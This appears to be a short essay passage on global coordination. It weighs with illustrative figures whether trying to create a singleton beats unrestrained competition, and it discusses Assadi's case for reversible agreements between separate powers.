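Whether trying to create a singleton is worthwhile depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Suppose competition would achieve 30% of the value of the best possible future, a good singleton would achieve 90%, and a tyranny would achieve none. The attempt would then be worthwhile only if the chance of a good singleton were greater than one in three. If competition would achieve 60%, the chance would have to be greater than two in three. A regime that caused widespread suffering would be worse than nothing, which would raise the threshold further. Nobody has good estimates of these figures, which is a reason to prefer agreements that people can reverse.

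Assadi suggests that agreements between separate powers may be more promising than a world government. Societies that stay separate can still learn from one another, and members can withdraw if an agreement turns out badly. But the freedom to withdraw also weakens agreements as a defence against the erosion of values, because a member can leave once sacrificing the protected value becomes profitable enough.
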